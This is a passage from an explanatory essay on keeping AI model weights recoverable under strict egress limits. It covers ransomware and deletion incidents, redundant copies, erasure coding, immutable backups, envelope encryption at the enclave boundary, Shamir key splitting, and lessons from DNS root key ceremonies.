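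1. The attackers get in, for example with a stolen password or through unpatched software.
2. They move through the network until they control an administrator's account.
3. They use that account to find the backup system and delete its copies, or shorten the time it keeps them.
4. They encrypt the live data everywhere at once.

The third stage can come days or weeks after the first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises organisations to keep some backups offline because many kinds of ransomware delete or encrypt any backup they can reach. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but its findings are consistent with the agency's advice.

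In August 2023, attackers encrypted the server disks of the Danish hosting company CloudNordic, along with its primary and secondary backups. CloudNordic had been moving servers from one data center to another and did not know that some of them were already infected. During the move, its staff connected those servers to the internal network that it used to manage all its machines. The attackers used that network to reach the central administration system and the backup systems. CloudNordic refused to pay the ransom, and most of its customers lost all the data they had stored with it.

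The company had followed the usual advice to keep more than one backup, but both could be reached from the same network. It reported no sign that the attackers had copied large amounts of data out. An egress limit would have made no difference. Attackers can encrypt or delete files while sending almost nothing through the boundary, so a limit that would delay theft by a year might not hinder sabotage at all.

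Attackers have since adapted the method to cloud services. In August 2025 Microsoft described an attack by a group it calls Storm-0501, which took over an administrator account in a victim's cloud. The group copied data out, then deleted the originals along with snapshots and backups. When protective settings blocked some of the deletions, the attackers removed those an administrator could remove and tried to encrypt the remaining data. They used the cloud's ordinary management commands to destroy the data, so they needed no malicious software for that step.

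That case shows why a copy should count as immutable only if even an administrator can't switch off the protection, since an attacker could steal the administrator's password. Immutability also doesn't help if the copy was already damaged when the developer made it, and attackers may wait until older copies have been deleted. Tampering with a checkpoint without destroying it is a separate danger, which matters when the developer restores it.

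### Deletion and failed providers

Someone with the right access can do the same damage without ransomware. In 2018 a former Cisco engineer, Sudhish Ramesh, got into the company's cloud systems about five months after resigning and deleted 456 virtual machines. More than 16,000 accounts on its Webex Teams service stopped working, some for up to two weeks. An AI developer's administrators, or a former employee who still had access, could delete its checkpoints in a similar way.

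Mistakes can be just as destructive. In December 2021 an error in a backup program deleted about 77 TB of research data from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage. A script in the program was supposed to delete old log files, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the system, had replaced it while the old version was still running. Fourteen research groups lost files, and four of them could not restore theirs from other backups. Backup software generally has permission to read every file and delete old copies, so a fault in it can affect a lot of data.

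Keeping copies far apart does not protect them from a command that applies to every location. In 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper had its Google Cloud systems duplicated in two locations. Google staff had left a setting blank when they created the service, so it was set to be deleted automatically after a fixed term. When the term ended, the service disappeared from both locations at once. UniSuper recovered because it had backups with another provider, and Google reported that backups in a separate Google storage service had also survived. Members still could not use their accounts for about a week.

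A continuously updated duplicate is particularly weak against deletion because it copies the deletion too. A backup needs to keep older versions for at least as long as a mistake or an attack might go unnoticed. Sending checkpoints over a capped link has one small advantage here, since a copy that arrives slowly is out of date but may predate the damage.

A backup can also become unreachable because the company storing it fails. In September 2013 the cloud storage company Nirvanix told its customers that they had about two weeks to remove their data before it closed, and later gave them until mid-October. Some of them had far more data than they could move in that time. A storage site with a strict egress limit could not send back a full training state that quickly. Someone else will also sell or reuse a failed provider's disks, so a developer would want any copy on them to be encrypted,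 with the keys stored elsewhere.

### Failures by reach

The cases differ more in how far the event reached than in how violent it was. A copy helps only if the event doesn't reach it. The table sorts failures by reach and lists the minimum a copy needs to survive each one.

| Reach | Typical causes | Cases | Where a copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Worn-out disk, broken server | Everyday failures | On another device |
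| Room | Electrical fire, water leak | Hillsboro | In another room with separate power |
| Site | Large fire, strike on one facility | Daejeon, Delhi, Strasbourg | At another site |
| Region | War, earthquake, flood | AWS in Bahrain, Yandex | Beyond the range of the same event |
| Credentials | Ransomware, insider, faulty command | CloudNordic, Cisco, Kyoto, UniSuper | Where those credentials cannot change or delete it |

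The first four rows differ in how far the damage reaches, and each includes the area covered by the one before it. A copy that survives the loss of a region therefore also survives a broken disk. In practice the boundaries are less clear, because smoke and water spread beyond the room where a fire starts, and what counts as a region depends on the disaster. It might be a river valley in a flood, but in an attack by an armed state it is everything within range of that state's drones and missiles.

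The threat in the last row doesn't depend on distance. One administrator's account may control machines on three continents but not an unplugged drive on the shelf beside them. That drive survives ransomware but burns in a fire, while a second data center run from the same account survives the fire but not the ransomware. Keeping both copies covers both events unless they happen at once. An attacker with credentials might try to arrange that by deleting the online copies while a site is already down.

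A provider's failure belongs in the same row if we take "credentials" to mean control more broadly. When a company closes, all the copies it stores can become unreachable that day, wherever its buildings are.

Of the failures in the table, the loss of a site, the loss of a region and the misuse of credentials are the hardest for an AI developer to protect against. A weight enclave sits in one facility, so copies inside it can protect only against the loss of a device or a room, and against misuse of credentials if the developer keeps one copy that no administrator controls. To survive the loss of the site, the developer has to keep a copy somewhere else. Giving that location its own administrators keeps one stolen password from reaching both copies, but it also puts more people in a position to steal the model.

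## Redundant copies inside the enclave

An egress limit caps only what leaves the weight enclave, so a developer can copy a checkpoint between machines inside the enclave as often as it likes. Each copy takes seconds or minutes. Large training runs already depend on such copies because their hardware breaks too often for them to finish otherwise.

### How often training runs fail

Training runs mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a single GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would lose one roughly every hour. One failure usually stops the whole run, so doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between interruptions. *SPARe* (2026) says researchers have confirmed this pattern on real clusters.

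Other components and software fail too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale at Meta. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, reports in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that a run training a model with 102 billion weights on 480 GPUs failed about every 56 hours. Scaled up in proportion, that would be one failure every 16 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

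The close match is partly luck. Another Meta run, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one interruption about every 50 minutes at that rate. Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours.

### Saving and reloading

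In a large run, no single GPU holds the whole model. The developer splits the weights and the optimizer's averages across many GPUs, and each GPU saves its own part. A typical save has three steps:

1. Each GPU copies its part into the ordinary memory of its machine. The optimizer waits for this to finish, since it would otherwise change the numbers halfway through.
2. Training resumes while a background process writes the copy to a drive or to shared storage.
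3. When every part has arrived, a coordinating process marks the checkpoint as complete. After a crash, the software ignores any checkpoint without that mark.

Writing checkpoints in the background saves time. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026), saving a model with 3 billion weights to a local drive stopped training for 28.6 seconds when training waited for the write to finish, and for 8.4 seconds when it didn't. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that background saving shortened the training of two models by 4% and 9%, compared with stopping every 30 minutes to save. The background process can also run separately from the training job, as in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so that it finishes writing even if training crashes.

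Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes the work since the last one. If each save pauses training for a time P and failures come a time M apart on average, the best interval is approximately

I = √(2 × P × M).

In the main phase of the run that Lablup studied, P was about 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, which gives an interval of 45 minutes. The developers saved about every 2.2 hours. By the same model, saves and lost work took up 2.2% of their training time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. An abnormal stop lost about an hour of work on average. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives an equivalent formula and gives an interval of 48 minutes for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights.

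Each Lablup checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per weight, which is within the 12 to 14 bytes calculated for a training state with Adam.

Reloading took much longer than saving. After a restart, the machines needed 33 minutes on average to load the checkpoint and the training data. They used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed, so a faster network would probably not have helped much. With 60 machines, the team also hit a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests with two to four, so a developer has to test at full scale to know its recovery time.

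Restarting everything becomes impractical in the largest runs. At 100,000 GPUs, a full restart took up to 10 minutes and failures occurred every 18 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore train 10 to 20 replicas of the model at once, each on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and it copies the current training state from a healthy one. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%. The run still writes a checkpoint to persistent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Failures are more frequent than that, but this checkpoint is needed only if every replica stops at once.

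### Four places to keep a copy

**The memory of other machines** is the fastest place to save to. Gemini, a 2023 research system unrelated to Google's model, popularised this approach. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a later version that saves after every training step, so training loses only seconds of work after a failure. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for an ordinary save that training has to wait for.

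ByteDance's software keeps each backup outside the group of machines it protects, because when the software cannot tell which machine in a group is faulty, it removes the whole group. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead copy to a neighbouring machine in the same rack (a cabinet of servers), which is faster but loses both copies if the rack fails. They accept this risk because rack failures are rare and their system also writes to persistent storage. In tests with 20-billion-weight models on 16 GPUs, recovery took about 9 seconds from a machine's own memory, 18 from its neighbour's and 24 to 26 from storage.

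Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a developer that kept checkpoint copies only in memory could lose the whole training run in an outage, even if no hardware was damaged.

**Local drives** keep their contents without power. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes saving a 923 GB checkpoint to a training machine's own drives in about 70 seconds and accepting its loss if the machine is replaced. Drives also create a theft risk that memory doesn't. Solid-state drives caused 30 of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU run, and a technician who removes a failed drive may be carrying part of a model, or all of it if one machine held the full checkpoint. The developer should encrypt these drives and destroy failed ones inside the enclave.

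**Shared storage** is a pool of drives that every machine in the cluster can reach, so a checkpoint there survives the loss of the machine that wrote it. Guo and Tomlinson note that the storage system can also hide its own disk failures from the training job. But shared storage is slower. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* reports that saves that training had to wait for took 2.0 to 7.7 times as long on network storage as on local drives. Shared storage can also cause failures. ByteDance recorded 1,104 errors from its file storage system, one reason its engineers preferred to keep checkpoints on the training machines.

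Shared storage has room for old checkpoints as well as the latest one. In 55 days, the storage that Lablup monitored grew by about 510 TB, mostly because of checkpoints. Old ones are useful because some faults damage the model without stopping the run. In one case at Meta, a faulty machine made 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, jump to enormous values. Every checkpoint saved after such a fault contains the error, so engineers have to restore one saved before it.

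**A separate store in another building**, inside the same secure perimeter, is the only one of the four that can survive the loss of the main building. Buildings on a single campus are close enough for a 400-gigabit link, which can copy a 14 TB training state in less than five minutes. The same copy would take 162 days over a link capped at 1 MB/s.

The largest clusters already span several buildings. Meta's design keeps each replica within one building and spreads the replicas across buildings, so complete copies of the weights are in use in several places at once. If one building burned down, the others would still hold the current training state in memory. But Salpekar and colleagues designed the system to handle machine failures, and their experiments did not simulate the loss of a building.

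The SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to stay within one facility, so a second building could be part of the same enclave only if the whole campus counted as one facility. Thiergart and colleagues provide for encrypted connections between nearby buildings through hardened conduits with alarms. But if the second building counted as a separate enclave, the egress limit would apply to a backup sent there.

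### Erasure coding

Erasure coding gives similar or better protection than full copies while using less space. It splits the data into pieces and adds parity pieces calculated from them. In the simplest case, a developer stores two numbers, A and B, on separate drives and their sum on a third. If any one drive fails, the missing number can be worked out from the other two.

Reed–Solomon coding, the most common method, extends this to any number of losses. Just as two points determine a straight line, ten points determine a unique polynomial curve of degree nine or less. The software treats ten pieces of data as ten points, finds the curve through them and stores four more points from that curve as parity. Any ten of the 14 points determine the curve, so they can recover all the data.

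For a 14 TB training state, each piece is 1.4 TB. The table compares this "10+4" code with three full copies. The last column assumes that each copy or piece is on its own device, and that each device has an independent 1% chance of failing before anyone can replace it.

| Method | Space used | Losses it always survives | Chance of losing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 42 TB (3 times) | Any 2 | 1 in 1 million |
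| 10+4 erasure coding | 19.6 TB (1.4 times) | Any 4 | About 1 in 5 million |

Repairs take more work than they would with full copies. To replace a lost 1.4 TB piece, the system has to read ten others, 14 TB in all, instead of only 1.4 TB. This method suits a large store of checkpoints that the developer rarely reads.

Erasure coding can also protect memory. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) used Reed–Solomon coding to repair damaged parts of the training state in GPU memory. It stored the parity in each machine's ordinary memory to save GPU memory, and protected that parity with a second set. If the GPU still worked after a failure, training could continue without going back to a checkpoint, and recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpointing systems tested. If the hardware was broken, it had to fall back on a checkpoint.

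The pieces need to be far enough apart that one event cannot destroy more than four. If a rack holds five, one rack failure can destroy the checkpoint. With seven pieces in each of two buildings, losing either building destroys the checkpoint. To survive the loss of a building, each would need ten different pieces, which takes twice the space of the original, the same as keeping a full copy in each. A developer could instead split the 14 pieces among four buildings, with at most four in each, or spread them among distant sites.

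### Why more local copies stop helping

The table's last column covers only independent failures, but a site loss destroys every device at once, whatever the method. If each of n copies has a chance p of failing on its own in a year, and the site has a chance s of being lost, the chance of losing everything rises from pⁿ to approximately

pⁿ + s.

Suppose that p is 1% and s is 1 in 1,000. The second figure is only an assumption.

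| Copies at the site | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

Keeping a second copy in the enclave cuts the risk of losing the checkpoint about tenfold. A third copy cuts the remaining risk by less than a tenth, and seven more make almost no difference. Independent failures would destroy all three copies only once in a million years, but losing the whole site, and every copy in it, is about a thousand times more likely. Erasure coding within the enclave can't reduce the risk below that of losing the site either.

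A different value of s would raise or lower the floor but not remove it. In a country at war, s might be 1 in 20, and a third copy in the same building would then add almost no protection. To get below the floor, the developer has to make the loss of the whole site less likely or keep a copy somewhere else.

### Separating buildings on one campus

A second building on the same campus can lower the floor if the two buildings rarely fail together. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 consists of an 8 in 10,000 chance of losing only the main building and a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole campus. With a copy in each building, the chance of losing both copies falls to about 2 in 10,000, a fifth of the original risk, because separate fires in both buildings in the same year are very unlikely. This assumes the buildings don't share equipment that could spread a failure from one to the other.

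Fire is the main concern. Walls, floors and doors built to resist fire for a set time divide a building into compartments. These compartments give firefighters a chance to stop a fire before it reaches the next room, but smoke can travel through air ducts and damage electronics far from the flames, so a backup store needs its own ventilation as well as its own compartment. Compartments help most against small fires, and a separate building is safer.

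Batteries need particular care because lithium batteries were involved in the Daejeon fire and probably the one in Delhi. An overheating lithium cell can set off the cells next to it, and the gas systems that protect many server rooms can put out the flames without cooling the cells enough to stop this. Firefighters may then need large amounts of water, which runs down through the building. Batteries are safest in a separate structure outdoors. If they have to be indoors, they should be in a separate compartment that is neither next to nor above the checkpoint storage.

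A failure in shared power or cooling is more likely to shut down both buildings than to destroy their data, but it still delays recovery because an intact backup can't be used until its servers are running again. The Strasbourg fire also damaged part of a second OVHcloud data center, and two others on the site escaped the fire but had no power for days. Separate electrical supplies, generators and cooling loops would let one building keep running while firefighters cut the power to the other. Separate fire suppression would also help, because a shared water supply or control panel can fail for both buildings at once.

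Security requirements make this separation more expensive. Under the SL5 draft, the protected area needs a continuous barrier on all sides, and every pipe, duct and cable that passes through has to preserve it, so separate systems add openings to protect. In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas as an open question, and they also leave open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer designing a campus now has to decide both without waiting for the standard, because moving a battery room or adding a second cooling plant later is much harder.

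None of this helps much against a flood, an earthquake or a military attack. AWS lost data in two zones in Bahrain, and buildings on one campus are usually closer together than zones are.

### Immutable and offline copies

Ransomware also limits how far extra copies can reduce the risk. If c is the yearly chance that someone misuses an administrator's access to destroy every copy within reach, the total risk is roughly pⁿ + s + c. Extra copies under the same administrators don't reduce c, wherever they are stored.

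An immutable copy reduces c because it is locked until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service offers one lock mode that users with special permission can override and another that nobody can override, not even the account's owner. Only the second meets the definition of immutable. The storage system itself must also enforce the lock, because an attacker who controls the backup software can change that software's settings.

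An attacker might still get around a strict lock. If the system relies on a clock that administrators can change, setting the clock forward could make the lock expire early. An attacker could also bypass the storage software. Guo and Tomlinson warn about baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators restart and reconfigure a server remotely, whatever operating system it runs. Someone who took over a storage server's controller could start the machine with different software and wipe the drives.

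The backup store therefore needs its own management network, which CloudNordic's backups lacked, and its own administrators, who have no control over the training cluster. The cluster's administrators should have no accounts on the store, and the cluster should be able to add checkpoints but not alter old ones. The store also needs a limit on how much the cluster can write each day, or an intruder could fill it with useless data that nobody can delete.

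Dual approval protects against a dishonest administrator or a single stolen password. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes a control that requires two people to approve the deletion of backups, but it belongs to the contingency planning family, which the SL5 draft leaves out. The draft does require dual authorisation for sensitive commands, and Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people to hold the highest clearance when the command involves model weights. They suggest enforcing this with cryptography, such as by giving each person only part of the secret needed to run the command. Each organisation decides which commands to include, and deleting or shortening the lock on a checkpoint should be among them.

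NIST advises rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also advises considering the risk of delay where safety requires an immediate response, but delay matters little here because deleting a backup is rarely urgent.

Keeping copies locked for as long as an intruder might go unnoticed takes a lot of storage. Locking one 14 TB training state a day for 30 days takes 420 TB, or 588 TB with 10+4 erasure coding. Hourly locks would take 24 times as much. The cluster Lablup studied had about 2,250 TB of shared storage, so daily locks are realistic for a large developer, while hourly ones would be expensive. With daily locks, a developer could lose up to a day of training progress in a ransomware attack, although it may lose less than an hour in an ordinary hardware failure.

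An offline copy, such as an unplugged drive on a shelf, doesn't depend on a lock. But the drive has to be connected while the developer writes to it, and an attacker already in the system could damage it then. Rotating at least two sets of drives keeps one set unplugged at all times. Because people have to swap the drives by hand, offline copies will usually be older than immutable ones.

Drives on a shelf are also easier to steal than copies in the cluster's memory, which are spread over many machines and disappear when the power is cut. A few drives can hold a whole model. The developer should encrypt them and keep them in a safe that takes two people to open, preferably in the second building. The SL5 draft already requires at least two authorised people to be present in the protected area at all times. Guards should also search anyone leaving, as in Greenblatt's design. Because there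 is never a legitimate reason to take these drives outside the perimeter, the guards can treat any drive found at the exit as a theft.

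## Encrypted backups with the keys held elsewhere

A checkpoint can survive the loss of its site only if there is a copy outside the enclave. Encrypting that copy makes it less dangerous, because nobody can read it without the key. A developer could keep encrypted checkpoints in ordinary cloud storage on another continent and concentrate on guarding the keys.

### How envelope encryption works

The usual method, envelope encryption, uses two keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Making a backup takes five steps:

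1. A random number generator produces a new 32-byte data key for this checkpoint alone.
2. Software cuts the checkpoint into chunks and encrypts each one with the data key. It also gives every chunk a short tag, which will no longer match if anyone changes the chunk.
3. The software encrypts the data key with the wrapping key and erases the unencrypted original.
4. The encrypted checkpoint, or ciphertext, goes to storage outside the enclave. The encrypted data key can go with it or somewhere else.
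5. The wrapping key, or at least the half of it that decrypts, stays in hardware security modules at another location.

After a disaster, one of those modules decrypts the data key, and the recovery machines use it to decrypt the checkpoint.

Chunks are needed partly because AES-GCM, the most common way to encrypt and tag data together, can handle only about 69 GB at a time. A 14 TB training state therefore needs more than 200 chunks. Smaller chunks are more practical because a damaged one is quicker to find and download again. Using 64 MB chunks would produce about 219,000 of them, and their 16-byte tags would add only 3.5 MB in total.

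Someone who controls the storage could still rearrange the chunks or leave some out. To prevent this, the software includes the checkpoint's name, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks when it calculates each tag. An attacker could also replace the newest backup with a complete older one, and every tag would still match. The developer therefore needs a list of its latest checkpoints, kept where the storage provider can't change it.

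With two layers of keys, the developer can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key for each backup, not the 14 TB of data. The developer can also make a backup permanently unreadable by destroying every copy of its data key, even if a lock on the storage prevents anyone from deleting the file.

### Protecting 32 bytes

An encrypted backup is as large as the original, so the developer has to exempt it from the cap. The developer can justify the exemption on the grounds that the ciphertext is useless to a thief. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a full training state offsite then takes about three hours. It would take seven years under a cap that makes stealing the weights take a year. With the exemption, a disaster would destroy at most about six hours of work.

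The exemption also means that the model's protection no longer depends on the size of the weights, which is what makes an egress limit work. Once the ciphertext is outside, the only remaining secret is a 32-byte key, about 60 billion times smaller than 2 TB of weights. A link that takes a year to send the weights can send the key in half a millisecond. To make stealing the key take a year as well, the developer would have to cap the link at one bit every 34 hours. At that rate, sending a single letter of text would take 11 days.

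A thief might not need the link to steal the key. A 32-byte key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 characters, and a patient person could memorise it as 24 words, so guards who search for drives wouldn't find it.

Keys are easier to guard than weights in some respects. A wrapping key can stay for years inside a sealed module that has no other function, whereas the weights have to be in the memory of thousands of GPUs while the model runs. But a key can be compromised more suddenly. If outbound traffic is capped so that copying all the weights would take a year, an intruder with a week of access gets about 2% of them, and staff may notice the traffic. Momentary access to the wrapping key is enough to read every backup made with it, and may not produce any traffic that staff could detect.

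A thief needs the ciphertext as well as the keys, so access controls on the storage are still worth having. They are a weak second defence, though, because the developer deliberately chose ordinary storage.

### Telling a backup from a theft

A filter at the enclave's boundary can't tell an encrypted backup from weights that an intruder has encrypted with a key of their own.

A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem. Before letting a file out, it could have a hardware security module unwrap the data key, then check that the key decrypts the file. The intruder can pass this test by choosing the data key, keeping a copy and then wrapping it in the normal way. The developer could restore the model from this backup, but the intruder could read it too.

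Encryption protects a backup only if no one else knows the data key, and inspecting the file can't show whether someone does. Exempting encrypted backups from limits on bulk transfers is therefore safe only if the encryption happens somewhere an intruder doesn't control, with keys the intruder can't choose.

### An encrypting device at the boundary

The developer can meet both conditions by putting a separate encrypting device on the only fast line out of the enclave. The cluster sends the device an unencrypted checkpoint. The device generates the data key, encrypts the chunks, wraps the key and erases the unwrapped copy. It then sends the encrypted chunks and the wrapped key to a fixed destination. The cluster can't supply a key, read one or set any of the random values. All other traffic leaves through the capped link.

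The device should also limit how much it sends, for example to one training state a day. If every backup has the same size and leaves at the same time, an intruder can't send signals by varying the size or timing. Such signals from the cluster would be a minor problem anyway, because they carry only a few bits at a time and the cluster's secrets are all large. Small leaks from the device are more serious, because a single 32-byte key can expose a whole checkpoint.

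The developer therefore has to trust several things about the device, including that its random number generator is unpredictable. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The affected keys looked normal. Combining the output of two generators from different makers protects against a fault in either one.

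The device must also have the right wrapping key. If someone replaced the key with their own, they could read every later backup and the developer could read none. A restore drill would expose the swap, but possibly months later. At least two people should install the key together and check its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the key, against a copy from the site that holds the modules.

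Dishonest firmware is harder to catch, because the backups would still restore perfectly even if it generated data keys that its author could predict. The firmware should be short enough for outsiders to inspect in full, and the device should run only signed versions. A developer can also put two devices from different suppliers in series, as Thiergart and colleagues require for encryptors on links between sites. The second device then receives only ciphertext, so a thief has to defeat both.

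The last requirement is physical. No other cable may connect the cluster to the fast line, and the cluster must not be able to reach the port engineers use to manage the device.

Encryption could also take place inside the AI chips. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that encrypt data before it reaches the host machine, using keys the host can't access. That would move the trusted boundary as close to the weights as possible, but it would also spread it over thousands of chips, which are harder to inspect than one device at the boundary. Current products also fall short of the draft. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host's processor for this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks.

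The draft requires anything above the cap to travel on physical media, so it does not allow this kind of exemption. A developer worried about ordinary criminals would not need a rule this strict, but with an exemption, a single compromised device could let out the whole model at full speed. A developer that follows the draft could still use an encrypting device to write the drives.

### Splitting a key between people

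If one person controls the wrapping key, that person can steal every backup or make them all unreadable. A scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 divides a key into shares so that a quorum can rebuild it but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

The scheme relies on the same property of curves as Reed–Solomon coding, which here means that three points determine a quadratic curve. To split a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, a machine draws a random quadratic curve whose value at zero is the key, and gives each person a different point from elsewhere on the curve.

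Suppose the key is 42. The machine picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

It divides each result by 101 and keeps only the remainder, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.

| Holder | f(x) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 138 | 37 |
| 4 | 190 | 89 |
| 5 | 252 | 50 |

For any quadratic curve, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore calculate 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

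Holders 1 and 2 together know only that the key is the third share minus 96, plus 101 if the result is negative. The third share could be any number from 0 to 100, so the key could be too. Their two shares therefore contain no information about the key, and more computing power wouldn't help them find it.

The same method works for a real 32-byte key, with a much larger number in place of 101, and each share is about as long as the key. Erasure coding uses similar mathematics but doesn't provide this secrecy, because a piece of an erasure-coded checkpoint can be a piece of the weights.

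Splitting a key into shares protects it only while it is in pieces. The machines that split and reassemble the key each hold all of it, so both steps should happen inside a hardware security module. If a holder submits a false share, the reassembled key will be wrong, and the basic scheme doesn't show who was at fault. Recording a fingerprint of each share when the key is split makes it possible to identify that holder.

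The developer needs to split only the wrapping key. If the encrypting device has only the half of that key that encrypts, daily backups can run without anyone present, and the key holders have to meet only to set up the system or recover from a disaster.

### The internet's root key

A small group of people has guarded the root key of the domain name system (DNS) in a similar way since 2010. DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. The signatures form a chain that ends in this one key, which ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages through its IANA function.

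The root key is kept in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It comes out of its safe only for a ceremony. Ceremonies usually happen four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, which lists what happened at each one. Volunteers from outside ICANN, called Trusted Community Representatives, take part.

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the working keys that the root zone will use in the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA stores the file securely until the ceremony, when staff and volunteers take a module out of its safe, activate it together and use the root key to sign the working keys. The signatures last for the quarter, so the internet doesn't depend on the ceremony happening on an exact date.

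ICANN's original arrangement had two quorums. Each site had seven officers, and any three of them could activate a module there. Another seven people around the world held shares of a key that decrypted a backup of the root key, and it took five of them to rebuild that decryption key. Using the root key on site took fewer people than recovering it elsewhere, which makes sense because three dishonest officers would still have to get past the building's guards, safes and cameras.

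Organisers also use the ceremonies to replace officers and ageing equipment. The eastern site replaced one of its officers in November 2025. The western site introduced a backup module in February 2026, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*. On 12 August 2026 it signed the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroyed two old modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* includes the recording of the live broadcast and shows that the organisers kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

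In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so they attended remotely while ICANN's staff opened their deposit boxes and signed enough keys for nine months. This worked only because ICANN temporarily gave its staff powers that it normally divides. An AI developer might have to choose whether to do the same in a war or a disaster, when it most needs the key and the holders can't easily travel.

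ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware security modules were reaching the end of their life, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' group. ICANN then had to create another key for the new modules, which it published in January 2025 and planned to start using on 11 October 2026. In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, Wessels and Arends describe the key replacement as a multi-year process.

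ICANN could abandon its 2023 key because nothing depended on it yet, but a developer has to keep a wrapping key for as long as it needs the backups made with that key. The developer would also find it harder to notice problems, because a recovery key might sit unused for years, while the root key's holders meet every few months. Regular ceremonies would therefore help even when there is nothing to recover.

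A developer probably shouldn't copy the openness of ICANN's approach. ICANN broadcasts its ceremonies because the public has to trust the root key. If a developer published the names of the people who can unlock an advanced AI model, an attacker would know whom to bribe or threaten.

### When the keys are lost

Losing a wrapping key makes every backup it protects unreadable, however many copies exist. The loss can go unnoticed, because a device that has only the encrypting half of the key will keep producing backups that nobody can open. An attacker who wants to sabotage a developer could also destroy the keys instead of tracking down each copy of the data.

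Keys tied to particular chips are especially easy to lose. The SL5 draft describes accelerators with identity keys that the manufacturer builds in permanently, which stops a thief from decrypting a stolen drive on another machine. But if only the chips in one building can decrypt a checkpoint, a fire that destroys them also makes the backup unreadable. Even a module that survives the fire may have lost its keys, since some tamper protection erases a device's secrets when sensors detect unusual heat or someone opening the case.

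One remedy is escrow, which means keeping another copy of the wrapping key, whole or in shares, with someone outside the system that normally uses it. If an outside company holds the copy, the key can survive a disaster or a dishonest administrator at the developer. But the company could go bankrupt, suffer a break-in or receive a court order. Giving it only one share, well short of the quorum needed to rebuild the key, limits the harm in all three cases.

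Escrow also has to outlast the hardware that holds the keys. If a wrapping key can't leave one manufacturer's modules, the developer has to re-encrypt every data key under a new wrapping key before the last module fails. This is a small job, since a year of hourly backups has 8,760 data keys, which total 280 kilobytes. Key shares printed on paper or stamped into metal don't depend on a manufacturer, but a thief can copy them with a camera.

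The other remedy is to release the key to replacement machines after checking them, a process called attestation:

1. A replacement machine creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one inside its protected hardware.
2. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the machine, its software and the temporary public key.
3. A key server at another site checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the software against an approved list.
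4. The server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so only that machine can read it.

This takes minutes and nobody has to travel. It depends on what Guo and Tomlinson call a hardware root of trust, a component that verifies software before it runs and protects the machine's keys. The server also has to survive the disaster, and its list has to include whatever replacement hardware the developer can get, which may differ from the original hardware.

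Attestation is also weaker against someone who owns the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to a server, but a thief could buy one. With a stolen attestation key, the thief could make an insecure machine look like an approved one and request the data key from the key server.

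The safest arrangement combines a quorum of people, who decide whether a recovery is really under way, with attestation, which restricts the machines that can receive the key. A rushed or deceived quorum then can't easily send the key to the wrong machine, and a forged attestation isn't enough by itself to obtain the key.

### Too few holders or too many

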